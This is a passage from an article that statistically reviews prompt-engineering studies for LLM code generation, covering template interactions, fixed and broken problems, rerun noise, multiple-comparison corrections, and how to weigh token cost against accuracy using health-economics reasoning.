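For GPT-4.1-mini, Jadhav and colleagues found no significant pair, which they consider consistent with its near-zero interactions. The claim that the model families differ needs a direct test. GPT-4o-mini's average interaction is 9.3 points lower than GPT-4.1-mini's, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 7 points if the noise in the two averages is independent. The models' baselines also differ, which Makin and Orban de Xivry warn can produce spurious interactions. GPT-4.1-mini's baseline is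 already 87.2%, so single elements have little room to improve it, and the predictions can't overshoot by much.

### What survives in the 27 templates

Chance alone doesn't explain the wide spread of GPT-4o-mini's scores. With noise of 2.2 points per score, the best and worst of 27 equally good templates would differ by about 9 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's differ by 14.6. For the GPT-4.1 models, Wang's rule of thumb gives an expected gap of about 7 points. The observed gaps are 6.7 and 6.1, so the 27 templates may all be equally good for these models.

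Averages over many templates are more reliable than comparisons with a single baseline. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) fits a regression across every combination of prompt elements, so each estimate uses all the prompts. An interaction can enter the model only after the elements that form it, and each term must pass a Bonferroni-corrected threshold. The demonstration used 8,192 prompts that all asked for the answer to 3 + 2, so its results may not apply to other questions.

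Jadhav and colleagues' published averages allow a rough version of this analysis for GPT-4o-mini. Grouping the 27 templates by whether they contain any format instruction and any urgency text gives these average pass rates:

| | No urgency text | Moderate or extreme urgency |
|---|---|---|
| **No format instruction** | 71.7% (3 templates) | 81.3% (6 templates) |
| **JSON or XML** | 79.0% (6 templates) | 78.5% (12 templates) |

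Urgency text raises the score by almost 10 points when there is no format instruction and has no effect when there is one, so the interaction is −10 points. The standard error of the interaction is about 2 points if the noise in the 27 scores is independent. If the templates within each group all rise and fall together, it is about 4.4 points, which still gives p = 0.02. Format and urgency therefore probably do interact for GPT-4o-mini, but this analysis is post hoc and needs new data to confirm it.

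The pattern suggests that the format instruction and the urgency text are substitutes, since either one helps but adding the other brings no further gain. One possible reason is that without either, the user message contained only the opening of the function and no request. Almost any extra sentence might have made a usable reply more likely.

The results for o3-mini fit this explanation. The model doesn't accept system messages, so the persona text went into the user message too. Its baseline was 59.8%, and every other template scored at least 77%. Jadhav and colleagues instead suggest that structured formats complement the model's hidden reasoning. Their extractor recorded how it found the code in each reply. Those records would help separate unusable replies from wrong programs, but the paper doesn't report the counts.

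XML's advantage over JSON also looks real. It averages 6.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 points for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o-mini difference is at least two standard errors, even under the pessimistic assumption about noise.

### Fixed and broken problems

An edit to a prompt can leave the pass rate unchanged while changing which problems the model solves. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes on HumanEval and on 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 mini altered the problem descriptions in three ways: replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones, deleting one constraint, and adding typing and formatting errors. Ten models then answered each original and altered version once.

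On HumanEval, vaguer wording lowered the pass rate by an average of 7.1 points, and deleting a constraint lowered it by 11.8. On LiveCodeBench, the averages were only 0.2 and 0.9 points. Akli and colleagues then counted the problems each change fixed or broke. With vaguer wording, the ratio of fixed to broken problems averaged 0.40 on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that vaguer wording has two effects on LiveCodeBench that cancel out. In their view, it removes information the model needs, but also cues that lead it to recall a wrong solution.

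Random variation would also produce a ratio near 1. If an edit has no effect, a problem solved with probability p goes from fail to pass with probability (1 − p)p and from pass to fail with probability p(1 − p). These are equal for every problem, so fixes and breaks should balance overall.

The 0.99 is the average of ten ratios, one for each model. The totals for vaguer wording on LiveCodeBench are 411 fixed and 430 broken, a ratio of 0.96. For deleted constraints, the average ratio is 0.89, but the totals are 294 fixed and 387 broken, a ratio of 0.76. One model with a ratio of 2.00 raises that average.

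The contrast between the benchmarks also depends on how many problems the models initially failed. Vaguer wording broke about one in six of the solved problems on both benchmarks. But the models initially solved 73% of HumanEval and only 24% of LiveCodeBench, so LiveCodeBench had far more failures that an edit or a lucky sample could turn into passes. Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller net effect on LiveCodeBench to its richer descriptions, which repeat information in constraints and examples. This explanation may hold for deleted constraints, which broke 15% of the solved problems on LiveCodeBench and 20% on HumanEval.

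### Rerunning an unchanged prompt

To separate cancelling effects from random flips, the evaluator has to run the original prompt again. For a problem with chances p_A and p_B of being solved under the original and altered prompts, the probability that the two results disagree is

$$p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)=p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)+(p_A-p_B)^2$$

The first two terms on the right sum to the average rerun disagreement rate, which is how often each prompt disagrees with its own rerun, averaged over the original and altered prompts. The last term is the squared change in the chance of success, which is positive whether the edit helps or hurts. If the two prompts disagree with each other more often than this average rate, the edit has an effect, even when its gains and losses cancel in the pass rate.

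In the running example, A and B disagree on 21 problems. If the rate in *WatchPoint* applies here, each template would disagree with its own rerun on 19. The excess is two problems, or 1.2% of the benchmark. Taking the square root gives a typical change of 11 percentage points in a problem's chance of being solved, although an excess of two problems could easily be due to chance.

Akli and colleagues did not rerun the unchanged prompts. They argue that temperature zero makes reruns identical, but they cite *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), which found that it does not. They later concede that small flips may reflect variation in the output.

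How much variation between runs matters depends on the model and the task. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature zero, but all of them were correct and differed only in details such as variable names and comments. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the verdict changes rather than infer it from changes in the text.

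Even when a model's answers are perfectly repeatable, any edit to the prompt can tip a close choice between two tokens and so change the program for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. A second edit that leaves the prompt's meaning unchanged controls for this.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used such a control on medical questions. The model's answer changed 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone doesn't show bias. In their main analyses, they matched the share of tokens changed in the paraphrase to the share changed in the edit, because larger edits should change more answers. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The method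 can still detect real effects, and it found gender bias when the task was to guess people's occupations from their biographies.

Akli and colleagues' formatting errors can serve as a rough control of this kind, since they were supposed to leave the task's meaning intact. The paper doesn't list their fixes and breaks, but subtracting the other two edits from its overall totals gives these numbers for LiveCodeBench:

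| Edit | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting errors | 296 | 338 |
| Deleted constraint | 294 | 387 |
| Vaguer wording | 411 | 430 |

Deleting a constraint fixed almost exactly as many problems as adding formatting errors did. Vaguer wording fixed 115 more, so it may have an effect of its own. But it probably also changed more of the text, and Akli and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, did not match the size of the edits.

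Akli and colleagues' main evidence that the fixes were not due to chance is that some problems improved in several models. Vaguer wording fixed 69 problems in at least two of the ten models, and deleting a constraint fixed 27. If the fixes had fallen on problems at random, the numbers would have been about 60 and a little over 30. The ratio of fixes to breaks on the 69 problems is 3.08, but that figure is circular because Akli and colleagues selected these problems for having at least two fixes each, which guarantees 138 of the 154 fixes they counted.

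Akli and colleagues also read individual fixes to find out why they worked. In one problem about the shortest route through a set of cities, deleting the upper limit on road lengths turned a wrong program into a correct one. They suggest that the limit had led the model to associate the problem with number overflow and use the wrong formula. They gave a causal explanation for all but four of the 54 fixes they examined for Claude Sonnet 4.

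An explanation like the one for the road problem can sound convincing even if the original prompt would also have produced a correct program on a second try. Readers could test this by running both prompts ten times on each of these problems. If the original keeps failing and the shortened prompt keeps passing, the deleted line mattered for that model, and restoring other lines one at a time would show whether its content was responsible. Akli and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say that confirming the causes will take controlled experiments.

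## What studies of code prompts found when they tested

*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on five common additions to a coding prompt, using 221 Python tasks from open-source projects. The plain prompt for each task only describes what the function should do. The additions are the function's signature (its name and parameters), two examples of inputs with their correct outputs, a list of available packages, an instruction to think step by step, and the persona of a developer who follows best practices. Including or omitting each addition gives 32 templates. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, all from 2024, each generated code for every prompt three times.

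GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% with the step-by-step instruction alone to 57.5% with the signature and examples. Luck could explain much of that 10.4-point gap, because it is the difference between the best and worst of 32 templates. If any two templates disagreed on 13% of the tasks, as in the running example, the best and worst of 32 equally good templates would score roughly 6 points apart, even after averaging three runs.

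Khojah and colleagues' regression on the pass rates is better evidence because it uses all 32 templates to estimate each effect. The signature significantly helped all three models, and the examples helped GPT-4o and Llama. The package list, step-by-step instruction and persona had no significant effect on any model, and combining techniques generally brought no further gain.

The paper plots the regression coefficients without giving their values, but its other results limit how large the signature's effect can be. GPT-4o passed 52.2% of all prompts, and no template scored below 47.1%, so the 16 templates with a signature can't have beaten the 16 without one by more than about 10 percentage points on average.

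Khojah and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. With five techniques and all their interactions, the regression has up to 31 effects per model, or 93 in total, and about five of these would be significant by chance. The signature's effect is unlikely to be one of them because it appears in all three models. But the paper concludes that personas, step-by-step instructions and package lists lower correctness but make the code cleaner, and its regression doesn't support the claim that they lower correctness.

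Without a signature, more programs failed because of mismatched arguments. The benchmark's tests call each function with particular arguments, and a model given only a description has to guess their number and order. Some of the gain from adding a signature therefore comes from supplying a detail that the tests require and the plain prompt omits. HumanEval's problems already include a signature, so adding one there should have little effect.

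### Showing the model the tests

A prompt can supply even more information by including the tests themselves. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems. The prompt included none, about half, or all of the tests. Two other versions included the tests with an instruction not to use them when writing the code.

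| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All the tests | All the tests, with "do not use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether the prompts changed the code's similarity and the number of edited lines, but not whether they changed the pass rates. For the full set of tests, the totals are enough to show that all five gains in solved tasks are significant. OpenCoder had the smallest gain, from 26 solved tasks to 56. In the least favorable case, where the two sets of solved tasks don't overlap, 56 tasks would be solved only with the better prompt and 26 only with the other, and the p-value would still be about 0.001.

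The ban on using the tests had much less effect on pass@1, changing it by at most 3.2 points in either direction, whether the prompt showed half the tests or all of them. But it changed the programs a great deal. With the ban, Phi-4's code was much closer to what it wrote without any tests, and the difference was statistically significant.

A higher score from including tests in the prompt doesn't necessarily mean the model programs better, because the same tests determine the score. A model can write code that passes them but fails on other inputs. But a team that already has tests for the function it wants can also put some in the prompt and keep the rest to check the result.

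### 258 significant results out of 288

The dual-reasoning study by Tan and colleagues has the most thorough statistics of these experiments, but its main subject is safety. Each prompt contains an ordinary coding task plus an instruction to rename a parameter to an offensive word. The dual-reasoning template makes the model check the request for harmful language, state the task's goal and constraints, and then write the code. It also includes one worked example.

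Tan and colleagues compared this template with four alternatives: the bare prompt, "Let's think step by step", a short safety reminder, and the same template without the example. Across six models, two benchmarks and six measures, this made 288 comparisons. They used McNemar's test for the pass/fail measures and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test for the graded scores. They counted a result as significant only if its Holm-corrected p-value was below 0.05 and its 95% bootstrap interval excluded zero.

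Of the 288 comparisons, 258 met both conditions, but these are far from 258 separate findings because four of the six measures use the same safety-and-correctness score. Two report the score itself, one on a scale from 0 to 4 and the other from 0 to 1, and two count how often it reaches a threshold. Only 48 of the comparisons concern pass@1.

The non-significant results were all either differences in pass@1 or comparisons with the version that lacked the example. Tan and colleagues explain the non-significant pass@1 differences by saying that scores are often near the ceiling. That fits GPT-5.4-mini, the newest model, which scored about 95% with nearly every template. But it was the only model above 90%, and it accounts for just eight of the 48 pass@1 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini had room to improve on the second benchmark, where it scored 81.2% with dual reasoning and 80.8% with the step-by-step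 instruction. Those two templates may be about equally good at producing correct code.

The tests also count repeated tasks as separate ones. The first benchmark's 820 items are HumanEval's 164 problems, each repeated with five different offensive words, and the choice of word should rarely affect whether the program works. GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 on these items rose from 71.8% with the bare prompt to 87.1% with dual reasoning, which is equivalent to solving about 25 more of the 164 problems. Even if the two prompts failed on entirely different problems, so that 46 were solved only with dual reasoning and 21 only with the bare prompt, p would be 0.002. The model's 4.7-point gain on the other benchmark is less certain.

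CodeGemma, an older model with 7 billion parameters, gained 27 points from dual reasoning on one benchmark and lost 24 on the other. Tan and colleagues inspected its answers on the second benchmark and found that most contained only prose, with no program to extract. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the loss is weak evidence about the quality of CodeGemma's code.

### A style request worth 64 points

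Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026), in *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, asked 13 models to solve HumanEval's problems in Java using the Singleton pattern, which allows a class only one instance. None of the problems requires this pattern. In the first of four strategies, the prompt only asked for the pattern. In the other three, a program checked the answer and gave the model feedback it could use to revise. The feedback was only a verdict in one strategy, a list of missing features in another, and that list plus two example classes in the third.

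One would expect a pointless constraint to do nothing or some harm. The changes in pass@1 ranged from −32.3 to +64.0 points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Change when asked for the pattern | Range over all four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 83.5% | −1.2 | −1.2 to 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 0.0 | −1.2 to +0.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 | 61.0% | −26.2 | −26.2 to −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | −21.3 | −32.3 to −21.3 |
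| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.9% | +34.1 | +14.0 to +34.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | +55.5 | +22.0 to +64.0 |

Kjellberg and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare each strategy with the plain prompt on each model, and 31 of the 52 comparisons were significant. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons, but 23 of the significant results had p-values below 0.001 and would almost certainly pass Holm's method. The four with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 would fail it, and they include all three 6.1-point gains for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

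The main problem is the baseline score of 4.3% in Java, which is hard to believe because GPT-4o mini solved at least 70% of the same problems in Python, with stricter tests, under every template that Jadhav and colleagues tried. The plain prompt asked for Java code without comments or explanations, while the Singleton prompts mentioned a "primary class" and the requests for revision asked for "the complete code". A likely explanation is that the plain prompt often produced fragments that didn't compile with the tests, and that any mention of a class fixed this. If so, a plain request for a complete class would have brought much the same gain, and running that prompt as a control would show whether it does.

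### Significant and tiny

A statistically significant difference can also be very small. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts, from 18 to 77 lines long, that asked models to write unit tests for 100 Python classes. It tested them on ten configurations of models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The outcome was the mutation score, which is the share of small changes a tool makes to a class, such as replacing a plus with a minus, that the tests detect.

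A two-way analysis of variance found a statistically significant effect of the prompt (p = 0.007), but the choice of prompt accounted for only 0.56% of the variance in mutation scores (eta-squared = 0.0056). The scores typically had a standard deviation of around 8 points, so the four prompts' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The analysis used 2,099 test suites, enough for a prompt effect of only 0.36% of the variance to be significant.

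The choice of model had an eta-squared of 0.0216, 3.9 times the prompt's. Al-Ahmad and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a model before tuning the prompt. But eta-squared is a share of variance, which is in squared units, and the square root of 3.9 is about 2, so the models' averages were only about twice as far apart as the prompts'. Both effects look small partly because the total variance includes differences between easy and hard classes, which a paired analysis would remove.

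The interaction between prompt and model was also significant, and its eta-squared of 0.0238 was the largest of the three. Chance alone would produce about half of that, because the interaction has 27 degrees of freedom. The rest comes mainly from Claude. Claude Opus without extended thinking scored 94.3% with the longest prompt and 84.3% with another, while no other company's model varied by more than about 4 points across prompts. The template that did worst with Opus is worded as if example test cases would be provided, but the printed version contains none.

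These scores exclude test suites that didn't run, and the prompt also affected how many ran. The shortest prompt produced suites that ran for 57.1% of the combinations of model and class. The longest prompt, which Al-Ahmad and colleagues designed, had the best mutation score on seven of the ten configurations, but its suites ran for only 48.8% of the combinations. An unpaired test of this difference gives p = 0.0002, though it treats the 1,000 combinations as independent when they come from only 100 classes. For a developer who wants working tests, the 8-point difference probably matters more than the differences in mutation score.

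### Information about the task against tone and style

A plausible rule is that adding information about the task has larger and more repeatable effects than changing the tone, persona or style of the prompt. Tests, signatures and examples of correct behavior are information in this sense. The results above support the rule in part:

| Change to the prompt | Adds task information? | Effect on pass@1 |
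|---|---|---|
| All tests shown (Ben Sghaier and colleagues) | Yes | +20 to +31 points, 5 of 5 models gain |
| Half the tests shown (Ben Sghaier and colleagues) | Yes | +12 to +19 points, 5 of 5 models gain |
| Signature (Khojah and colleagues) | Yes | Significant gain in 3 of 3 models |
| Two input-output examples (Khojah and colleagues) | Yes | Significant gain in 2 of 3 models |
| Package list (Khojah and colleagues) | Yes | Not significant |
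| Persona (Khojah and colleagues) | No | Not significant |
| "Do not use the tests" (Ben Sghaier and colleagues) | No | −2.7 to +3.2 points |
| "Think step by step" (Tan and colleagues) | No | −17 to +12 points |
| Request for the Singleton pattern (Kjellberg and colleagues) | No | −26 to +56 points |

The results support the claim about repeatability fairly well. Visible tests and signatures helped every model. The step-by-step instruction raised DeepSeek Coder's pass rate by 12 points on one of Tan and colleagues' two benchmarks but lowered it by 7 on the other. The Singleton request raised pass rates for six models and lowered them for six others.

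The largest effect in the table comes from a request about style, so the claim about size is wrong as stated. Dual reasoning is another exception, since it raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 15 points although its template adds no facts about the coding task. Such large effects occurred mostly with older or smaller models, and often where a template changed whether the model returned a complete, gradable program. Jadhav and colleagues' urgency text, which seemed to help only when the prompt contained no other request, may be another such case.

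Adding information to a prompt also doesn't always help. In *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation* (2024), Fagadau, Mariani and colleagues sent the coding assistant Copilot 124,800 prompts, covering 200 Java methods with every combination of eight prompt features. Examples and a summary of the method's purpose helped, but descriptions of boundary cases, such as an empty input, and limits on the inputs' size made no significant difference.

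Fagadau and colleagues also found that writing in the present tense seemed to help, which would be purely an effect of style. With half of the 124,800 prompts in each tense, a difference of 0.6 points is statistically significant under the unpaired chi-squared test they used, even though the prompts cover only 200 methods. The effect of tense could therefore be significant but too small to matter.

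Wrong or misleading information in a prompt can harm the generated code. Khojah and colleagues first introduced their package list with "The function uses the following packages", and models used packages that the function didn't need. They changed the sentence to say that the function had access to the packages but didn't necessarily use them. Al-Ahmad and colleagues traced most of Claude's failed test suites to a line in the template that sometimes miscapitalized the class's name. Claude copied the line exactly, so the import failed.

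Examples count as task information only if they show what the requested function should do. Kjellberg and colleagues' two example classes showed the pattern instead, and with those examples GPT-4o mini's gain fell from 64 points to 22. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 techniques, including one that retrieves similar solved problems. That technique was the best at writing test assertions and translating code, but with o3-mini it was the worst at generating code.

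In that comparison, Santana Junior and colleagues wrote ten wordings of each technique and spread them evenly over the problems, which is a good design for studying techniques. But they scored code generation with CodeBLEU, which measures resemblance to a reference solution and is a poor guide to correctness. The best technique averaged 24.4, a plain instruction 23.2 and the worst technique 13.5. They ranked the techniques without testing the differences for statistical significance, so the 1.2-point lead over the plain instruction is weak evidence of any benefit.

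Evidence from outside controlled experiments is consistent with the rule, though it concerns other outcomes. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) examined developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. The odds of getting usable code roughly doubled with each step up a scale of how much context the prompt gave, while requests to verify the result made no significant difference. Developers who give more context may also ask for code more directly, so the context may not be the cause. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 113 studies of prompting for better code quality, found that just stating a requirement, such as secure or efficient code, helped less than expected. Many of the best recent methods instead give the model a diagnosis of the task or of its own weaknesses.

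The evidence better fits a narrower rule, that information helps reliably when the tests depend on it and the model can't infer it from the rest of the prompt. This explains why the signature and the visible tests helped and why a package list did so little. The gain also depends on the benchmark, because including a signature adds several points only where the original prompt omits it.

### How well the studies tested

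The five studies with the fullest comparisons of prompts differ widely in their statistics:

| Study | Paired test of the main outcome | Correction | Repeated answers | Intervals for differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | Unclear | None mentioned | Three | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | Holm | No | Yes |
| Al-Ahmad and colleagues | Yes for pairs, no for the overall analysis | Holm for pairs | No | No |
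| Kjellberg and colleagues | Yes | None mentioned | One strategy rerun | No |
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues | No test of pass rates | Only for code similarity and edits | Five | No |

None of these studies combines a paired test, a correction for multiple comparisons, repeated answers and confidence intervals. Those that repeated their runs made little use of the repeats. Khojah and colleagues' total for GPT-4o varied by only about 12 programs out of 7,072 from run to run, which implies that about 4% of results changed between two runs. At a temperature of 0.2, their three runs added little to what one would have shown. Ben Sghaier and colleagues generated five answers per task, but probably used only one of them for the four open models, because every pass@1 figure for those models corresponds to a whole number of the 148 tasks. Averaging all five would have given more precise figures without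 generating any more answers.

Kjellberg and colleagues reran their first strategy on all 13 models and judged the differences between runs too small to justify rerunning the others. They don't report how large the differences were. Their size hardly matters for the 55-point effects, but it would for GPT-OSS, whose 6.1-point gain amounts to ten problems.

Some studies report odds ratios as their effect size. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) does so for 460 Java and Python problems, with 95% intervals. The size of the lead can't be calculated from an odds ratio alone. Splits of 12 to 4 and 60 to 20 among the discordant problems would both give a ratio of 3, but on 460 problems the first is a lead of 1.7 points and the second is 8.7. Siddeeq and colleagues report the discordant counts and the difference in points with its interval, from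 which a reader can calculate the other statistics.

### Results on newer models

The strongest evidence for signatures, examples and visible tests comes from models of 2024 and 2025. Experiments on newer models have mostly tested instructions and found small effects on correctness. With GPT-5.4-mini, the step-by-step instruction raised pass@1 by 2.1 points on one of Tan and colleagues' benchmarks and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other. This agrees with Khojah and colleagues' finding of no significant effect. GPT-5 mini, released in 2025, lost at most 1.2 points under any of the Singleton strategies, while several older models changed by more than 20 points.

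Prompts may still matter for a model whose score is too close to the ceiling to show a large improvement. GPT-5.4-mini failed only about nine of the 164 HumanEval problems with the bare prompt, so no template could have raised its score by much. On the unit-test task, where there was more room to improve, Claude Opus 4.6's score still varied by 10 points between prompts. Missing information should remain a problem for stronger models. A better model may guess a function's parameters correctly more often, but if the description allows several reasonable choices and the tests accept only one, it will sometimes guess wrong.

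## Token cost as the deciding factor between comparable templates

In the running example, template B solved seven more problems than template A, but the difference was not significant, and B used 1,100 output tokens per problem to A's 400. A may well be the wrong choice here, although many people would choose it on the rule that, between two comparably accurate templates, the one with the lower token cost is better. Whether that rule gives the right answer depends on how the evaluator measures cost, what "comparable" means, and how many tokens a solved problem is worth.

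### What to count

Companies that sell access to a model charge separately for input tokens (the template and the problem) and output tokens, which usually cost several times as much. Customers also pay for a reasoning model's reasoning as output, even if they can't read it. Many companies discount cached input, meaning text at the start of a prompt that their servers have processed recently.

Caching can make a long template cheap because its fixed text repeats across problems. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and cached input tokens cost a tenth as much as ordinary ones, a 2,000-token block of examples costs the same as 400 output tokens without caching and 40 with it. The discount applies only if the examples come before the problem, because caching reuses only text that is identical from the start of the prompt.

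Asking a model to reason mostly adds output tokens. *AlgoPilot* (2026) reports token totals for four models that answered 2,220 reasoning and programming problems three times each. A prompt that made the model reason about which algorithm to use took 3% to 7% more input tokens than a direct prompt, and 52% to 87% more output tokens.

Counting only the visible answer can distort a comparison when the model also generates hidden reasoning. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports both token counts on HumanEval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Adding a worked chain of reasoning to the prompt raised the visible output by 38%, from 920 to 1,269 tokens per problem. The hidden reasoning fell from 636 to 540 tokens, so the total rose by only 16%. GPT-4o wrote the added chain of reasoning, and the cost of the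 template should include those tokens too.

A longer prompt can lower the total cost by shortening the model's reasoning. The method in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) adds reusable reasoning advice to the prompt for this purpose. The paper calculates cost from input and output tokens together, at a fixed price ratio for each model, and reports it as a percentage of the direct prompt's cost. This is a good format for comparing templates because token counts stay the same when prices change.

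A template's token total should include every call it causes, including failed attempts, replies that hit the length limit, and requests to repair badly formatted code. An evaluator who averages tokens only over solved problems will underestimate the usage of a template that uses many tokens on the problems it fails.

### Comparing skewed token counts

Models answer most problems briefly but use thousands of tokens on a few, so the mean token count can be far above the median. Suppose template A uses 400 tokens on every problem, while template B uses 600 on 95% of the problems and 10,600 on the other 5%. B's mean is 1,100 tokens, so it uses 2.75 times as many tokens as A in total. On the median problem, it uses 1.5 times as many, and the geometric mean of the per-problem ratios is 1.7.

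Wilcoxon's signed-rank test on the paired counts, or a paired t-test on their logarithms, can show that B usually uses more tokens. Neither test estimates the bill, which depends on the total number of tokens, but a paired bootstrap can. With the skewed counts above, eight problems account for nearly three quarters of B's extra tokens, and the 95% interval for the average difference runs from roughly 370 to 1,030 tokens. A report on cost therefore needs the totals as well as a typical ratio.

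### "Not significant" does not mean "comparable"

People who apply the rule usually call two templates comparable because a test found no significant difference between them. Health economists used to recommend the cheaper of two treatments on the same grounds, when a trial found no significant difference in effect. They called this cost-minimization analysis.

In *The death of cost-minimization analysis?*, Briggs and O'Brien (2001) argued that it is almost always a mistake to treat a statistically insignificant difference in effect as zero and choose the cheaper option. One of their examples is a Canadian trial of 659 heart patients that compared an implanted defibrillator with a drug. Patients with the defibrillator lived 0.23 years longer on average (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55, p = 0.16), but it cost $49,115 more per patient. Cost-minimization would have treated the survival gain as exactly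 zero and chosen the drug.

Briggs and O'Brien divide the extra cost of the defibrillator by the extra survival, which gives $213,543 per year of life gained, and report how uncertain that figure is. A health service might still reject the device because of its price, without assuming that it has no effect. A later analysis that pooled three defibrillator trials found that the devices cut deaths by 27% (p = 0.002).

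Different versions of McNemar's test give p-values of 0.13 and 0.19 for B's lead. The trial's p-value falls between them, and the same reasoning applies here. Since A might be 8.8 points worse than B, the evaluator can't call the two comparable with a 3-point margin, and the rule of choosing by token cost doesn't apply to this pair.

Briggs and O'Brien make an exception for trials designed to show equivalence. In their example, treating blood clots at home instead of in hospital saved $3,045 per patient. But the evidence they quote for equal safety is a p-value of 0.88, based on new clots in 11 of 151 hospital patients and 10 of 149 home patients. By a rough calculation, the 90% interval still includes a rate at home about 4 points higher than in hospital, which is large next to a rate of 7%. Designing a study to show equivalence is not enough if the interval is this wide.

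### A chain of cheaper templates

Teams that keep trimming their prompts apply the rule repeatedly, so small losses can add up. Suppose a team starts with a template that solves 138 of 164 problems (84%) and replaces it three times, each time with one that uses fewer tokens and solves five fewer problems. If 21 problems are discordant at each step, the split is 13 to 8 and the exact p-value is 0.38, so the team finds no significant loss at any step. But the last template solves 15 fewer problems than the first, and its pass rate is 75%, down 9 percentage points. Even if as many as 31 problems are discordant between those two templates, the p-value is 0.01.

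The mistake is to assume that if each template is not significantly worse than the one before it, the last is not significantly worse than the first. A non-inferiority test at each step reduces the accumulated loss but doesn't eliminate it, because three steps with a 3-point margin each can still lose up to 9 points.

Drug regulators use the term "biocreep" for a decline in effectiveness over successive non-inferiority trials. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe how this happens when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which researchers test the next one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drug trials, recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the trials that originally compared the reference drug with a placebo.

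The remedy is to keep the 84% template as a permanent reference and compare every candidate with it, using the same margin each time. With a 5-point margin and a large enough benchmark, the 81% template might pass, but the 75% template would not. When the team changes its model, it has to run both the reference and a bare request for code on the new one. If the reference no longer beats the bare request, it has no advantage left to preserve, and the team can start again from the cheapest prompt. Testing more candidates also raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the usual corrections for multiple comparisons apply.

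### The price of an extra solved problem

Even a real difference in accuracy may be too small to pay for, and a doubtful one may be worth a bet. B uses 700 more tokens on each of 164 problems, or 114,800 in total, and solves seven more:

$$\text{cost per extra problem solved}=\frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{extra problems solved}}=\frac{114{,}800}{7}=16{,}400\text{ tokens}$$

At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, this comes to 16 cents. If B's advantage is 9.7 points, the top of its 95% interval, the token count falls to about 7,200. At the bottom of the interval, B solves fewer problems than A and costs more, so A is the better choice at any token price.

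*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares a small Qwen model with its reasoning switched on and off. Accuracy was 77.1% with reasoning and 53.0% without, at 8,728 and 1,943 tokens per question. The paper reports this as 281 extra tokens per percentage point gained. That figure is per question, and a percentage point is one question in a hundred, so each extra correct answer took about 28,000 tokens.

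To decide between the templates, the user has to put a value on a solved problem. Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, give the formula that health economists use, which carries over directly:

$$\text{net benefit of B}=\text{value of a solved problem}\times(\text{rate}_B-\text{rate}_A)-\text{extra cost per problem}$$

Under the expected-value rule, the user chooses B if the best estimate of its net benefit is positive, whatever the p-value. Dakin and Wordsworth trace this position to the health economist Karl Claxton, who called it the irrelevance of inference. The user has to choose a template either way, and a 5% significance threshold doesn't take into account how harmful each mistake would be. In Claxton's view, uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research.

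The two rules can lead to opposite choices. In a Scottish fertility trial that Dakin and Wordsworth reanalysed, insemination led to six more births per 100 women than waiting (p = 0.09). Each extra birth cost £5,604, and in surveys a birth was valued at £10,000 or more. The expected-value rule therefore favors insemination, while cost-minimization favors waiting.

For the two templates, the extra cost is 0.7 cents per problem, and the answer depends on what a solved problem is worth:

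| Value of a solved problem | Lead at which B breaks even | Chance that B is worth its tokens | The same, if the user expects small differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 7.0 points | 16% | below 1% |
| $0.16 | 4.3 points | 50% | 4% |
| $0.50 | 1.4 points | 85% | 51% |
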